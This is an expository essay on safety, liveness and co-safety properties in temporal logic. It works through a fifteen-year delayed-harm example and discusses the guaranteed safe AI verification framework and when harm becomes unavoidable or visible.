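# Safety and Liveness Properties in Specifications of Delayed Harm

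## Executions, temporal formulas and the problem of delayed harm

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a system meets a precisely stated requirement. Requirements are divided into safety properties, whose every violation shows in some finite sequence of events, and liveness properties, which no finite sequence can violate. The requirement that an act never leads to a catastrophe seems to be a safety property, since any catastrophe must happen on a particular day. If that day is many years after the act, however, people may have lost their last chance to prevent the harm long before anyone sees it. What a proof, a test or an alarm can achieve in that case depends on the exact requirement, which takes a little notation to state.

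### Executions and properties

In *Safety and Liveness Properties*, an introduction for software engineers, Wayne counts anything with changing state as a system, including a person waiting for a bus. An execution, or trace, is one complete history of a system and its surroundings, represented as an infinite sequence of states or events. In Wayne's example, a program starts with a number x at 0 and loops forever, raising or lowering x by one on each pass and wrapping around so that 2 goes up to 0 and 0 goes down to 2. The program has infinitely many executions, such as 0, 1, 2, 0, … and 0, 2, 0, 2, …, even though x has only three possible values.

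In *Safety versus Liveness*, Lamport treats a program that halts as repeating its last state forever, so one definition covers programs whether or not they halt. This convention also suits delayed harm, because an execution continues after the project that caused the harm has ended.

A trace can be defined to record different things. In Katoen's *Safety and Liveness Properties* (2019), it omits the states and records only the set of basic propositions true at each step. If AP is the set of propositions, a trace is an infinite word over the alphabet 2^AP, the set of all subsets of AP, so three propositions give an alphabet of eight letters.

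A property is a set of executions, and a system has the property if all its executions are in the set:

Traces(system) ⊆ property.

Wayne's program has the property "x is always 0, 1 or 2". It lacks the property "x returns to 0 at some later time", because 0, 1, 2, 1, 2, … is one of its executions. If a fair coin decides every step, the probability that x never returns to 0 is zero, but the program still lacks the property because a program has a property only if all its executions satisfy it.

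### The release example

Let each step be one year. The propositions *release*, *remedy* and *harm* are each true in any year when the named event happens and false in all others. A release can happen only in year 0. A remedy in any of years 1 to 5 prevents the harm. If there is a release and no remedy in those years, harm occurs in year 15, whatever anyone does from year 6 onward. Harm has no other cause and occurs in no other year.

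These rules are a miniature world model, that is, a mathematical description of how the surroundings respond to a system's actions. Four of the executions they allow are these:

| Execution | Year 0 (the act) | Years 1–5 (remedy works) | Years 6–14 (remedy has no effect) | Year 15 (visible harm) | Year 16 onward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timely remedy | release | remedy in year 3 | – | – | – |
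| No remedy | release | – | – | harm | – |
| Late remedy | release | – | remedy in year 8 | harm | – |
| No release | – | – | – | – | – |

As a trace, the execution with the timely remedy begins {release}, ∅, ∅, {remedy}, ∅ and continues with ∅, the empty set, forever.

The act occurs in year 0, the last chance of remedy is in year 5, and the visible harm occurs in year 15. The latency, the time from act to harm, is fifteen years, and no remedy is possible in the last ten. Years 6 to 14 are also uninformative, because they consist of nine empty sets in all three executions, whether there is a release with no remedy, a release with a timely remedy, or no release.

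"A remedy is still possible in year 3" is neither a safety nor a liveness property. Wayne's example of this type of statement is "if I roll a die, I might get a 6". Whether something could have happened can't be determined from one execution, because it depends on which other executions the system has.

### Temporal operators

Sets of infinite sequences are awkward to write down, but temporal logic has short formulas for many of them. In *The Temporal Logic of Programs*, Pnueli (1977) proposed using temporal reasoning to verify both sequential and parallel programs, and adapted one of his two formal systems from a tense logic. In *Verification of Concurrent Programs*, Manna and Pnueli (1981) presented temporal logic as a general tool for reasoning about sequences of states. A formula is true or false at a position in a trace, which here is a year. A system satisfies a formula if the formula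 is true at year 0 of every trace of the system. In the formulas that follow, ¬ means "not", ∨ means "or", ∧ means "and", and → means "if … then".

- **G p**, "always p", is true at a year if p is true in that year and in every later one. G ¬harm, "harm never occurs", is true at year 0 of the execution with the timely remedy and false at year 0 of the one with no remedy.
- **F p**, "eventually p", is true at a year if p is true then or in some later year. In the execution with the timely remedy, F remedy is true at year 0 and false at year 4, since the only remedy came in year 3.
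- **X p**, "next p", is true at a year if p is true in the following year. In the same execution X remedy is true at year 2 and false at year 0.
- **p U q**, "p until q", is true at a year if q is true then or later, and p is true in every year before that. (¬remedy) U harm is true at year 0 of the execution with no remedy. It is false for the late remedy, which comes before the harm, and false for the timely remedy, where harm never arrives.

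Operators can be nested, as in G(release → F remedy), which means that a remedy eventually follows every release. The execution with the late remedy satisfies this formula and still ends in harm, because F doesn't limit how long the remedy can take. Wayne observes that working specifications have "implicit timescales", since an invitation to brunch is no use if the friend receives it ten days late.

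Time-restricted operators make such a timescale explicit. F[a,b] p is true at year i if p is true in at least one year from i+a to i+b, and G[a,b] p is true at year i if p is true in all of those years. p U[a,b] q is true at year i if q is true in some year of that span and p is true in every year from i until then. With yearly steps, these forms are only abbreviations. F[1,2] remedy, for example, stands for X remedy ∨ X X remedy. In the execution with no remedy, G[0,10] ¬harm is true at year 0, but G[0,15] ¬harm is false.

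Two formulas now capture how a release and a remedy lead to harm or prevent it:

G(release → (F[1,5] remedy ∨ F[15,15] harm))

G((release ∧ F[1,5] remedy) → G ¬harm)

The requirement can be written in more than one way. To rule out harm, a specification could require G ¬harm, or it could require G(release → F[1,5] remedy), which means that every release is followed by a remedy one to five years later. An execution that obeys the rules satisfies either both formulas or neither. Without the rules, the formulas are not equivalent, because a trace with a release, no remedy and no harm satisfies G ¬harm but violates the second formula. The choice between a requirement about year 15 and one about year 5 therefore depends on how far one trusts the world model.

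### Guaranteed safe AI

The problem is now practical in AI because some researchers want developers of powerful systems to supply guarantees of this type. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue that above some threshold of risk or capability, developers should have to show that a system is safe, and that tests alone cannot show this. Testers can miss serious failures. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for several months, but users got round its precautions within a day of its release. Tests also support conclusions only about conditions similar to the test conditions, which makes long-horizon guarantees hard because inputs drift over the years and powerful AI will itself create unprecedented situations. With a latency of fifteen years, a test campaign of a few months also ends before the harm could appear.

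Some of the uses that Dalrymple and colleagues have in mind could well involve such latencies. One is an AI system that designs geoengineering measures to stabilise the climate without damaging the ecosystem. Their side effects might take decades to show.

Their framework has three parts. The world model describes how the AI system affects the outside world. The specification describes which effects are acceptable. The verifier provides a quantitative guarantee, ideally an auditable proof, that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. Statements about harm require a world model because without one, a verifier can check only how a system's outputs relate to its inputs, and harm depends on what those outputs cause.

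The formal version in their appendix goes as follows.

- A policy π takes the history of observations and actions so far to a probability distribution over the next action.
- A world model m takes a state and an action to a set of probability distributions over the next observation and state. It is a set because the modeller may be unable to put a single probability on some events, a condition known as Knightian uncertainty.
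- A specification ψ assigns to each pair of policy and world model a number between 0 and 1.
- A verifier V computes or estimates that number, and the system qualifies if the result lies in a range fixed in advance.

For the release example, ψ(π, m) could be 1 if no execution that π and m can produce together contains harm, and 0 otherwise. Because m is defined so that the next state depends only on the present state and action, the state in year 7 has to track the fifteen-year delay and record that a release went without remedy, even though none of the three propositions is true in that year.

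Dalrymple and colleagues also require the world model to cover all potential future effects of the system and its environment that bear on the specification and, where feasible, to over-approximate them conservatively. This requirement has no cut-off date, though they also discuss deploying a system for limited periods. To over-approximate is to include more executions than the world can produce. Suppose nobody knows when between years 10 and 25 the harm would come. A model with an execution for each of those years still supports a sound proof, provided the real course of events is among its executions.

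People disagree about whether such a model can be built for open-ended settings. Dalrymple and colleagues consider the objection that the world is too complex, for instance because of chaotic dynamics. They reply in part that the worst loss-of-control scenarios assume an AI that can reliably carry out complicated plans, and that if such an AI is possible, sufficiently accurate world models should be possible too. That seems a fair reply for harms that an AI plans, but a weaker one for a side effect that appears fifteen years later and that nobody, including the AI, foresaw. Dalrymple and colleagues add that every strategy for safe AI relies on some assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes these explicit.

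Good predictions are weak evidence that a model is adequate here. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey of 163 works, concludes that predictive accuracy alone does not establish safety, and lists errors in state and memory among the faults that can lead to unsafe decisions. The release example is an extreme case. In the execution with no remedy, a model that keeps no record of the release and predicts "nothing happens" every year is right about years 1 to 14 but wrong about the year when the harm occurs.

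Dalrymple and colleagues explain in a footnote that they use "safety" in the broader sense common in AI, for "the most important specifications of correct behaviour", rather than in the strict sense of formal methods. A "safety specification" in their framework can therefore be a safety property, a liveness property, a mixture of the two, or something that is not a set of executions at all, such as a bound on a probability. Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, gives a mixed requirement for a warehouse robot, "eventually deliver while always avoiding collisions", or F deliver ∧ G ¬collision. Whether a finite record can reveal a violation thus depends on the formula rather than on the label "safety specification".

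Work on the framework continues, with narrower near-term aims. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes formally guaranteed world models among its research directions and notes that they "remain challenging to construct". The largest effort described in these terms is *Safeguarded AI*, a £59m programme of the United Kingdom's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It has dropped its machine-learning strand and turned to verification tools and cybersecurity, where eight projects share £22m. In the programme's revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann judges timely international agreement on a "gatekeeper" workflow less likely than before. Under this workflow, powerful AI would act only through a verified checkpoint. Ammann also names climate and epidemiological models among possible further applications.

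When harm is delayed, the requirement that "no catastrophe ever results" involves separate questions, and a yes to one does not imply a yes to the next.

- Can anyone state it? G ¬harm is a formula, but it covers harm from every cause, and "results" refers to one cause in particular.
- Can observation refute it, and if so, in year 5 or only in year 15?
- Can a device that watches the execution and blocks some actions enforce it, when from year 6 no action helps?
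- Can a verifier prove it for every infinite execution of a world model?
- How do the answers change when a fixed number of years replaces "ever"? With ten years in its place, the execution with no remedy passes.

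## Safety, liveness and the theorem that splits every property

Whether a requirement is a safety property, a liveness property or neither depends only on the set of executions it allows. Lamport drew the distinction informally in 1977, and exact definitions followed in the mid-1980s.

### Bad things and good things

Robert Floyd had shown how to prove that a single-process program never stops with a wrong answer, and that it does stop. Few algorithms that run several processes at once have to stop, so Lamport (1977) generalised both properties in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*. A safety property states that "something will not happen", and a liveness property states that "something must happen". Lamport (2024) recalls in *A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* that he borrowed the names from Petri nets, a type of diagram for concurrent processes.

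These definitions do not use the words "good" and "bad", which appear in the version that *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) traces to Lamport. In that version, a safety property stipulates that some "bad thing" does not happen, and a liveness property stipulates that some "good thing" does. The paper then expresses both definitions as formulas.

Let Σ be the set of letters. In the release example, a letter is the set of propositions that are true in a given year. Σ* is the set of finite sequences of letters and Σ^ω the set of infinite ones. αβ stands for α followed by β, and σᵢ for the first i letters of σ. A property P is a **safety property** if

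∀σ ∈ Σ^ω: σ ∉ P ⇒ ∃i ≥ 0: ∀β ∈ Σ^ω: σᵢβ ∉ P.

In words, every execution that violates P has a bad prefix, which is a finite beginning that no continuation can turn into an execution satisfying P. Every longer finite beginning of the same execution is also a bad prefix.

The definition puts only two conditions on the bad thing. It must be discrete, meaning that it happens at an identifiable point. It must also be irremediable, meaning that nothing later can undo the violation, even if the damage is repaired. If doctors cured every victim by year 20, harm would still have occurred in year 15, and "never harm" would still be false. The definition sets no upper limit on i, which can differ between executions.

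P is a **liveness property** if

∀α ∈ Σ*: ∃β ∈ Σ^ω: αβ ∈ P.

In words, every finite sequence has some continuation that satisfies P. A finite record therefore cannot refute a liveness property, no matter how long it is or how badly things have gone so far.

Alpern and Schneider argue that the definition of liveness can't be any looser. If some finite sequence α had no continuation in P, then α would itself be a bad thing that P forbids, so P would be at least partly a safety property. The good thing, unlike the bad thing, doesn't have to be discrete. It can consist of infinitely many events, as when a process must make progress infinitely often.

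The only property that is both a safety property and a liveness property is Σ^ω, which allows every infinite sequence. Every violation of a safety property has a bad prefix, and a liveness property has no bad prefixes, so a property of both kinds has no violations.

### Good prefixes and co-safety properties

Some requirements can be conclusively met on a particular day. In *Model Checking of Safety Properties*, Kupferman and Vardi (2010) define a good prefix for a property P as a finite sequence whose every infinite continuation is in P. P is a **co-safety property** if every execution in P has a good prefix. Equivalently, the complement of P is a safety property, because a good prefix for P is a bad prefix for its complement.

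Co-safety is another way to formalize "something good happens". Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026) note in *The Infinite, in Finite Time* that one could read Lamport's informal notion of liveness this way, and that van Glabbeek has done so elsewhere. "The plant is eventually closed" is a liveness property under both this reading and Alpern and Schneider's definition, but "every release is eventually remedied" is one only under Alpern and Schneider's, because it has no good prefixes. Alpern and Schneider concede that nobody can prove a formal definition of safety or liveness correct, since "good thing" and "bad thing" are not themselves well defined.

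### Six requirements on the release example

The definitions cover all sequences of letters, including those that the rules of the release example exclude. A release followed by five years without a remedy is therefore not a bad prefix for "never harm". Under the rules harm must follow, but the definitions also allow the sequence to continue with empty sets forever, which satisfies the requirement. They also allow a release in any year, not just year 0.

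In these requirements, "contained" means that no harm has occurred. The requirement about the plant's closure uses a fourth proposition, *closed*, which is true in any year in which the plant that caused the release is closed.

| Requirement | Formula | Class | Shortest bad prefixes end with | Shortest good prefixes end with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never harm | G ¬harm | safety | harm | none exist |
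| Every release is eventually remedied | G(release → F remedy) | liveness | none exist | none exist |
| Every release is remedied within 5 years | G(release → F[1,5] remedy) | safety | the fifth year after a release without remedy | none exist |
| Harm eventually ceases for good | F G ¬harm | liveness | none exist | none exist |
| Contained until remedied | (¬harm) U remedy | neither (but co-safety) | harm before any remedy | a remedy before any harm |
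| The plant is eventually closed | F closed | liveness and co-safety | none exist | closure |

An execution violates **never harm** only if harm occurs in some year, and the record through that year is then a bad prefix. In the execution with no remedy, the shortest bad prefix has sixteen letters, one for each year from 0 to 15. No good prefix exists, because harm could still occur after any number of years without it.

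No finite sequence settles whether every release is eventually remedied, as Amjad and colleagues show for the equivalent pattern of requests and acknowledgements. After any finite sequence, a remedy in the next year followed by empty sets satisfies the requirement, while a release followed by empty sets violates it. The execution with no remedy violates the requirement only as a whole infinite sequence.

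Alpern and Schneider use properties of this type to reject a stricter definition called absolute liveness, under which adding any finite sequence to the front of an execution in P must give another execution in P. An execution in which nothing ever happens satisfies "every release is eventually remedied", but it no longer does if a single release is added to the front. Absolute liveness would thus exclude a property that clearly requires something good to happen.

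**Every release is remedied within 5 years** is a safety property because a release without a remedy violates it at the deadline. In the execution with no remedy, the shortest bad prefix runs from year 0 to year 5 and has six letters. The formula's syntax also shows that this is a safety property. Kupferman and Vardi report Sistla's result that a formula is a safety property if it applies "not" only to single propositions and its only temporal operators are G and X. The requirement meets this condition because F[1,5] remedy abbreviates a formula whose only temporal operator is X.

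If an execution is written with one letter for each year's state, "within 5 years" is a safety property under Alpern and Schneider's definition but not under Lamport's earlier one. Lamport assumed that repeating a state a finite number of times never changes whether an execution has the property, and Alpern and Schneider dropped this assumption. In this notation, repeating a letter adds a year, which can move a remedy from year 5 to year 6.

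**Harm eventually ceases for good.** Any finite sequence, even one with harm in every year, can continue with harmless years forever. The good thing is an infinite run of harmless years, and no finite part of it is enough because harm might resume. Manolios and Trefler (2003), in *A Lattice-Theoretic Characterization of Safety and Liveness*, classify the same pattern, described as "the number of a's is finite", as a liveness property. This requirement is useless for the release example because harm occurs only in year 15 in the execution with no remedy, so that execution satisfies it.

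"The plant is eventually closed" is a liveness property because closure can follow any finite sequence. Once the plant has closed, nothing later can make the formula false, so it is also a co-safety property. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, also classifies the general pattern F p as a co-safety property. An observer can therefore confirm this requirement but never refute it, whereas "never harm" can only be refuted.

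**Contained until remedied** is a co-safety property, because a remedy with no earlier harm is a good prefix. Bollig's table of formulas lists p U r as co-safety in general. The property is not a safety property, because an execution in which neither harm nor remedy ever occurs violates it but has no bad prefix, since the remedy could always still come the next year. It is not a liveness property either, because harm in year 1 with no earlier remedy is a bad prefix.

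Most properties are harder to classify. Naumovich and Clarke (2000), in *Classifying Properties*, warn that deciding whether a property is safety, liveness or neither can take significant mathematical insight. A computer can decide whether a temporal formula expresses a safety property, but Kupferman and Vardi report that this problem is PSPACE-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory.

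### Closed sets and dense sets

"Contained until remedied" looks like a prohibition (no harm before the remedy) combined with a promise (a remedy will come). Alpern and Schneider proved that every property, however it is written, can be split into two such parts. Their proof uses an observation, which they credit to Gordon Plotkin, that safety and liveness properties correspond to two standard types of set in topology, the branch of mathematics that deals with nearness and limits.

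The cone of a finite sequence α is the set of all infinite sequences that begin with α. A set is open if it is a union of cones, closed if its complement is open, and dense if it has at least one member in every cone.

- **Safety properties are the closed sets.** If an execution violates a safety property, it has a bad prefix α, and everything else in the cone of α violates the property too. The violations therefore form a union of cones, which is an open set, and its complement, the property itself, is closed. The same reasoning in reverse shows that every closed set is a safety property.
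- **Liveness properties are the dense sets.** "Every α has a continuation in P" and "P has a member in every cone" are the same statement.

Amjad and colleagues define the distance between two different executions as 2⁻ⁿ, where n is the number of letters before they first differ. The execution with no remedy and an otherwise identical one without harm share the 15 letters for years 0 to 14, so the distance between them is 2⁻¹⁵, or about 0.00003.

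A closed set contains the limits of its members. The property "a remedy eventually comes", written F remedy, is not closed. Executions in which the only remedy comes in year 10, year 100, year 1,000 and so on all satisfy it, but they converge to an execution with no remedy, which violates it.

The closure of P is the set of infinite sequences that no finite record can show to be outside P:

cl(P) = {t ∈ Σ^ω : every finite prefix of t is also a prefix of some execution in P}.

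The closure cl(P) is the set of infinite executions whose every finite prefix is also a prefix of some execution in P, so it contains P. P is a safety property exactly if cl(P) = P, and a liveness property exactly if cl(P) = Σ^ω, the set of all infinite executions.

### The decomposition theorem

**Theorem.** Every property P is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property.

The safety part is S = cl(P). The liveness part is L = P ∪ (Σ^ω \ cl(P)), which contains the executions in P and those that can be shown to be outside P from a finite record.

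1. **S is a safety property.** Suppose that t is not in cl(P). Then t has a finite prefix α that is not a prefix of any execution in P. No sequence that begins with α can be in cl(P), so α is a bad prefix for cl(P).
2. **L is a liveness property.** Take any finite sequence α. If some execution in P begins with α, that execution is a continuation of α in L. If none does, every infinite continuation of α is outside cl(P) and therefore in L. Either way α has a continuation in L.
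3. **Their intersection is P.** An execution in both S and L is in cl(P), so it can't belong to the part of L that lies outside cl(P). It must be in P. Conversely, P is contained in both S and L. ∎

Manolios and Trefler instead prove the second step by algebra, using the fact that the closure of a union is the union of the closures. Amjad and colleagues first show that every property is the union of a co-safety property and one that no finite record can confirm, and then take complements. They checked their proof with Isabelle/HOL, a program that verifies mathematical arguments, so an error in the theorem itself is very unlikely.

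Step 2 is something of a trick because it makes L a liveness property by admitting executions that have already gone irreparably wrong. The *Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems* (2020) call these executions "excess junk" that the safety property then removes.

### The two parts of "contained until remedied"

Let P be (¬harm) U remedy. A finite sequence has a continuation in P unless harm has occurred before any remedy, so cl(P) contains every execution in which harm doesn't come before the first remedy. It also contains the executions in which neither ever occurs. Temporal logic has an operator for this, the weak until, which drops the demand that the second event must happen:

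p W q = (p U q) ∨ G p.

The safety part is therefore (¬harm) W remedy. The only executions in cl(P) but not in P are those in which neither harm nor remedy ever occurs. L contains everything else, which gives

(¬harm) U remedy = [(¬harm) W remedy] ∧ [F(remedy ∨ harm)].

The liveness part might come as a surprise, since harm is one of two ways to satisfy it. Alpern and Schneider give a more natural split for "until" properties, with F remedy as the liveness part:

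(¬harm) U remedy = [(¬harm) W remedy] ∧ [F remedy].

Both equations are correct, so the decomposition is not unique. Their parts have these truth values at year 0 of the four executions:

| Execution | (¬harm) W remedy | F(remedy ∨ harm) | F remedy | (¬harm) U remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timely remedy (year 3) | true | true | true | true |
| No remedy, harm in year 15 | false | true | false | false |
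| Late remedy (year 8), harm in year 15 | true | true | true | true |
| No release | true | false | false | false |

The execution with no remedy passes a test for F(remedy ∨ harm) because harm occurs. *Security Science (SecSci), Basic Concepts and Mathematical Foundations* (2025) includes a similar example about a farmer who wants to shear her sheep at most once a year and use the meat only at the end. The liveness part alone permits histories that the safety part forbids, and according to the text, testing the two parts separately sometimes causes problems.

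The last two rows show defects in the requirement rather than in the split. With the late remedy, the years from 0 to 8 are a good prefix, so the requirement is permanently satisfied in year 8 even though harm occurs seven years later, because "until" covers only the time before the remedy. With no release, the requirement fails because there is nothing to remedy. Writing release → ((¬harm) U remedy) would repair this defect, but the late remedy would still pass.

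One can also carry out the split mechanically. Alpern and Schneider (1986), in *Recognizing Safety and Liveness*, do this with Büchi automata, which are finite-state machines that read infinite sequences. Such a machine accepts a sequence if it passes through an accepting state infinitely often, and rejects it at once if it has no transition for the next letter. A machine for "contained until remedied" needs two states:

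- *Waiting* is the initial state and is not accepting. The machine stays there while neither harm nor remedy occurs and moves to *remedied* when a remedy occurs. It has no transition for harm without a remedy.
- *Remedied* is accepting, and the machine stays there whatever it reads.

For the safety part, Alpern and Schneider delete any state from which the machine can't reach an accepting state, and make all the remaining states accepting. Here, only *waiting* changes. The machine now accepts if it stays there forever, so it recognises (¬harm) W remedy. For the liveness part, they make the same deletions, leave *waiting* non-accepting, and send every missing transition to a new accepting trap state. If harm occurs before any remedy, the machine now enters the trap and accepts whatever follows. It recognises F(remedy ∨ harm), the same liveness part that the theorem produced.

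### Every property is also two liveness properties

We learn little about a property P from the fact that it can be split. If P is already a safety property, the theorem splits it into P itself and the liveness property that allows everything. *Safety and Liveness of Quantitative Properties and Automata* (2023), which extends the theorem to properties with numerical values, notes that a liveness property can likewise be paired with the safety property that allows everything.

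**Theorem.** If Σ has at least two letters, every property P is the intersection of two liveness properties.

Choose two different letters a and b. Let A be the set of executions that end in a repeated forever, and B the set of those that end in b repeated forever. Both are liveness properties, because any finite sequence can continue with a forever or with b forever. They have no execution in common. Adding executions to a liveness property can't create a bad prefix, so P ∪ A and P ∪ B are liveness properties as well. Their intersection is

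(P ∪ A) ∩ (P ∪ B) = P ∪ (A ∩ B) = P ∪ ∅ = P. ∎

To apply this to "never harm", let a be the empty set and b the letter {remedy}. The two liveness properties are then:

- harm never occurs, or from some year on nothing ever happens;
- harm never occurs, or from some year on a remedy, and nothing else, occurs every year.

No finite record can refute either statement, but together they are equivalent to G ¬harm, which a single harmful year refutes. In the execution with no remedy, nothing happens after year 15, so the first statement is true and the second is false, though no finite prefix refutes the second. Nobody would write this specification on purpose, but it shows that a finite record can refute a list of requirements even if it can't refute any of them individually, so the classes of a specification's clauses don't determine the class of the whole.

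Two liveness properties can contradict each other. "The plant is eventually closed for good" and "the plant is eventually open for good" are both attainable after any finite history, but no execution satisfies both. Plotkin disliked the 1985 definition because the intersection of two liveness properties need not be a liveness property. By contrast, the intersection of safety properties is always a safety property, because it only combines their prohibitions.

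### Long delays

"Never harm" remains a safety property however long the harm is delayed, but a long delay can make it look like a liveness property. In each of the first fourteen years after the release, an observer checking the record would find no violation, much like an observer checking "every release is eventually remedied". If the project ends after ten years, the two requirements look the same to everyone who works on it.

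The similarity ends in year 15, because "never harm" has a bad prefix of sixteen letters and a liveness property has no bad prefixes. If a release in year 0 is never remedied and the latency is d years, the shortest bad prefix has d + 1 letters. A harm that appears after 10,000 years gives a bad prefix of 10,001 letters, and the definition of a safety property requires only that the prefix be finite.

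"Never harm" (G ¬harm) is still a safety property if nobody can put a limit on the latency. Each execution with harm has a bad prefix that ends in the year the harm occurs, even though no single number of years is enough for all of them. If harm is postponed forever, it never occurs, and the execution satisfies G ¬harm. In terms of distance, executions with harm in year 10, year 100 and year 1,000 come ever closer to a harmless one. "Never harm" is still a closed set, because a closed set has to contain the limits of its own members, and these executions are not members.

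A postponed remedy is different, because it violates "every release is eventually remedied" only if it is postponed forever. A remedy in year 30, fifteen years after the harm, satisfies G(release → F remedy) just as one in year 8 does. A proof that every release is eventually remedied therefore doesn't show whether the harm occurs.

Lamport made the same point about software in 1977. He wrote that when designing real programs, one wants to prove that something happens within a reasonable time, not just that it eventually happens. One of his examples is a program that starts with some positive whole number n and counts down to zero. It always stops, but n can be arbitrarily large, so no fixed number of steps is enough for every run. He therefore added a time limit t to the statement that one event leads to another, with t infinite where there is no bound. In the release example, a remedy can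 prevent the harm only if t is at most five years.

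## When harm becomes unavoidable and when it becomes visible

In the execution with no remedy, the shortest bad prefix of "never harm" ends with the harm in year 15, because Alpern and Schneider's definition also counts continuations that break the rules of the release example. If we count only executions that the world model allows, the shortest bad prefix ends in year 5, when the last chance of a remedy passes.

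### Bad prefixes relative to a model

Let M be the set of executions that a world model allows. Kupferman and Vardi, in *On Relative and Probabilistic Finite Counterability*, call a finite sequence u a bad prefix of a property P relative to M if

1. at least one execution in M begins with u, and
2. no execution in M that begins with u is in P.

(This is Gal Vardi, not Moshe Vardi, who wrote *Model Checking of Safety Properties* with Kupferman.) The first condition excludes records that are impossible in the model, such as one with harm in year 3. Without this condition, such a record would count as a bad prefix of every property, because no execution in M begins with that record.

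**Claim.** Relative to the release model, the shortest bad prefix of "never harm" in the execution with no remedy ends in year 5.

*Proof.* The record through year 5 is {release}, ∅, ∅, ∅, ∅, ∅. Under the rules, every execution that begins this way has harm in year 15. The record through year 4 can still continue with {remedy} in year 5 and empty sets afterwards. The model allows this execution, and it contains no harm. ∎

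A model can make the verdict earlier but never later, because any ordinary bad prefix that the model allows is also a bad prefix relative to the model. In the release model M, "never harm" and "every release is remedied within 5 years" have the same bad prefixes relative to M, because the same executions of M satisfy both.

A model can also change the class of a requirement. Kupferman and Gal Vardi call a property P a safety property relative to a model M if every execution in M that violates P has a bad prefix relative to M. They prove that this holds exactly when M ∩ P is an ordinary safety property. Their example is the liveness property "every request is eventually followed by a response". If a system can enter an error state in which it stops responding, a record that ends in that state with an unanswered request is a bad prefix relative to the system. The requirement "every release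 is eventually remedied" can change class in the same way. In the release model, a remedy can come in any year, even if it is useless by then, so the requirement has no bad prefix. If the model also had the remedy equipment scrapped after year 20, a release followed by twenty years without a remedy would be a bad prefix.

### Possible, unavoidable and out of one's hands

People who say that it is "too late" to prevent a harm, or "not too late", may have any of these conditions in mind:

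- *Harm is possible.* At least one continuation that the model allows contains harm.
- *Harm is unavoidable.* Every continuation that the model allows contains harm, so nobody can prevent it, even if everyone cooperates. For "never harm", this is the same as having a bad prefix relative to the model.
- *Harm is out of a party's hands.* The party has no strategy that surely prevents harm. Whatever it plans to do, the other parties or nature can act in such a way that harm follows.

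If harm is unavoidable, no party can guarantee avoiding it, and if some party cannot guarantee avoiding it, harm is possible. Neither converse holds in general. A party that makes every choice in the model can guarantee avoiding harm unless harm is unavoidable, while a party that makes no choices can guarantee it only if harm is impossible.

These are conditions on a point in the model, not on a single execution. In year 3 of the execution with no remedy, harm is going to occur but is still avoidable.

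### Working backwards from year 15

All three conditions can be computed from the harmful state backwards. The release model needs 18 states, few enough for an exhaustive search:

- *Start*, before year 0;
- U₀ to U₁₄, where Uₙ means that year n is over and there has been a release but no remedy in time;
- *Harm*, which follows U₁₄;
- *Clear*, in which no harm can come any more.

From *Start*, the next state is U₀ if there is a release and *Clear* if there is none. In states U₀ through U₄, a remedy in the following year leads to *Clear*, and otherwise the count goes up by one. From U₅ onward, the count goes up whatever anyone does. For example, a remedy in year 8 appears in the record, but the state still moves from U₇ to U₈.

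Harm is **unavoidable** from a state if it occurs even when all parties cooperate to prevent it. To find these states, we start with the set {*Harm*} and repeatedly add every state whose successors are *all* already in the set.

1. The only successor of U₁₄ is *Harm*, so U₁₄ joins the set.
2. The only successor of U₁₃ is U₁₄, so U₁₃ joins.
3. The same reasoning adds one state per step, until U₅ joins at step 10.
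4. U₄ has two successors, U₅ and *Clear*. *Clear* is not in the set, so U₄ stays out and the computation stops.

Harm is therefore unavoidable from the end of year 5. After k steps, the set contains exactly the states from which harm occurs within k years whatever anyone does. Every state still outside the set at the end has a successor that is also outside, so people who always move to such a successor never reach *Harm*.

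We find where harm is **possible** by adding every state that has *at least one* successor in the set. U₄ now joins because it can lead to U₅, and U₃, U₂, U₁, U₀ and *Start* join too. Kupferman and Moshe Vardi use this type of backward step to check whether a system can produce a bad prefix.

The set of states from which a party cannot guarantee avoiding harm depends on who chooses the next step at each state. If the party chooses, a state is added to the set only when all its successors are in it, because the party would otherwise choose a successor outside the set. If an adversary or nature chooses, one successor in the set is enough.

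Suppose the developer responsible for the release can carry out the remedy alone in years 1 and 2. By year 3 the substance has crossed a border, and in years 3 to 5 only the neighbouring country can carry out the remedy. The developer wants a guarantee that doesn't depend on the neighbour's goodwill, so it treats the neighbour as an adversary.

As before, the set first grows back to U₅. At U₄ the neighbour decides whether there is a remedy in year 5. It could decline, which leads to U₅, so U₄ joins. U₃ and U₂ join for the same reason. At U₁ the developer decides about year 2 and can still move to *Clear*, so U₁ stays out. In the execution with no remedy, the conditions then develop as follows:

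| At the end of | Harm is possible | Out of the developer's hands | Unavoidable | Visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| years 0 and 1 | yes | no | no | no |
| years 2 to 4 | yes | yes | no | no |
| years 5 to 14 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| year 15 | has occurred | yes | yes | yes |

The neighbour can prevent the harm until the end of year 5. In years 3 to 5, the developer can no longer guarantee prevention, but the neighbour still can. A gatekeeper that can block only some of a system's actions is in the developer's position once prevention depends on an action that someone else controls.

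It is harder to decide whether nature counts as an adversary than whether a neighbour does. Suppose that the developer can attempt a remedy alone in each of the five years, but that any attempt can fail. If nature counts as an adversary, every attempt might fail, so the developer has no strategy that surely prevents harm once the release has happened. But if each attempt independently works half of the time, all five fail in only 1 case in 32. A developer without a sure strategy can therefore still be in a fairly good position.

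Conversely, a model can allow a harmless future that has probability zero. In a different model, an unremedied release brings a one-in-ten chance of harm every year from year 6 on, forever. Harm is never unavoidable before it occurs, because it could fail to occur each year, but the probability that it never occurs is zero. For such cases, Kupferman and Gal Vardi define a probabilistic bad prefix as one after which a random continuation within the model violates the property with probability 1. They show that in a finite model, whether a prefix meets this definition depends only on which transitions are possible, not on their exact probabilities. If the chance of harm were one in a thousand per year, the same record would still be a probabilistic bad prefix, though the harm would typically take far longer to arrive.

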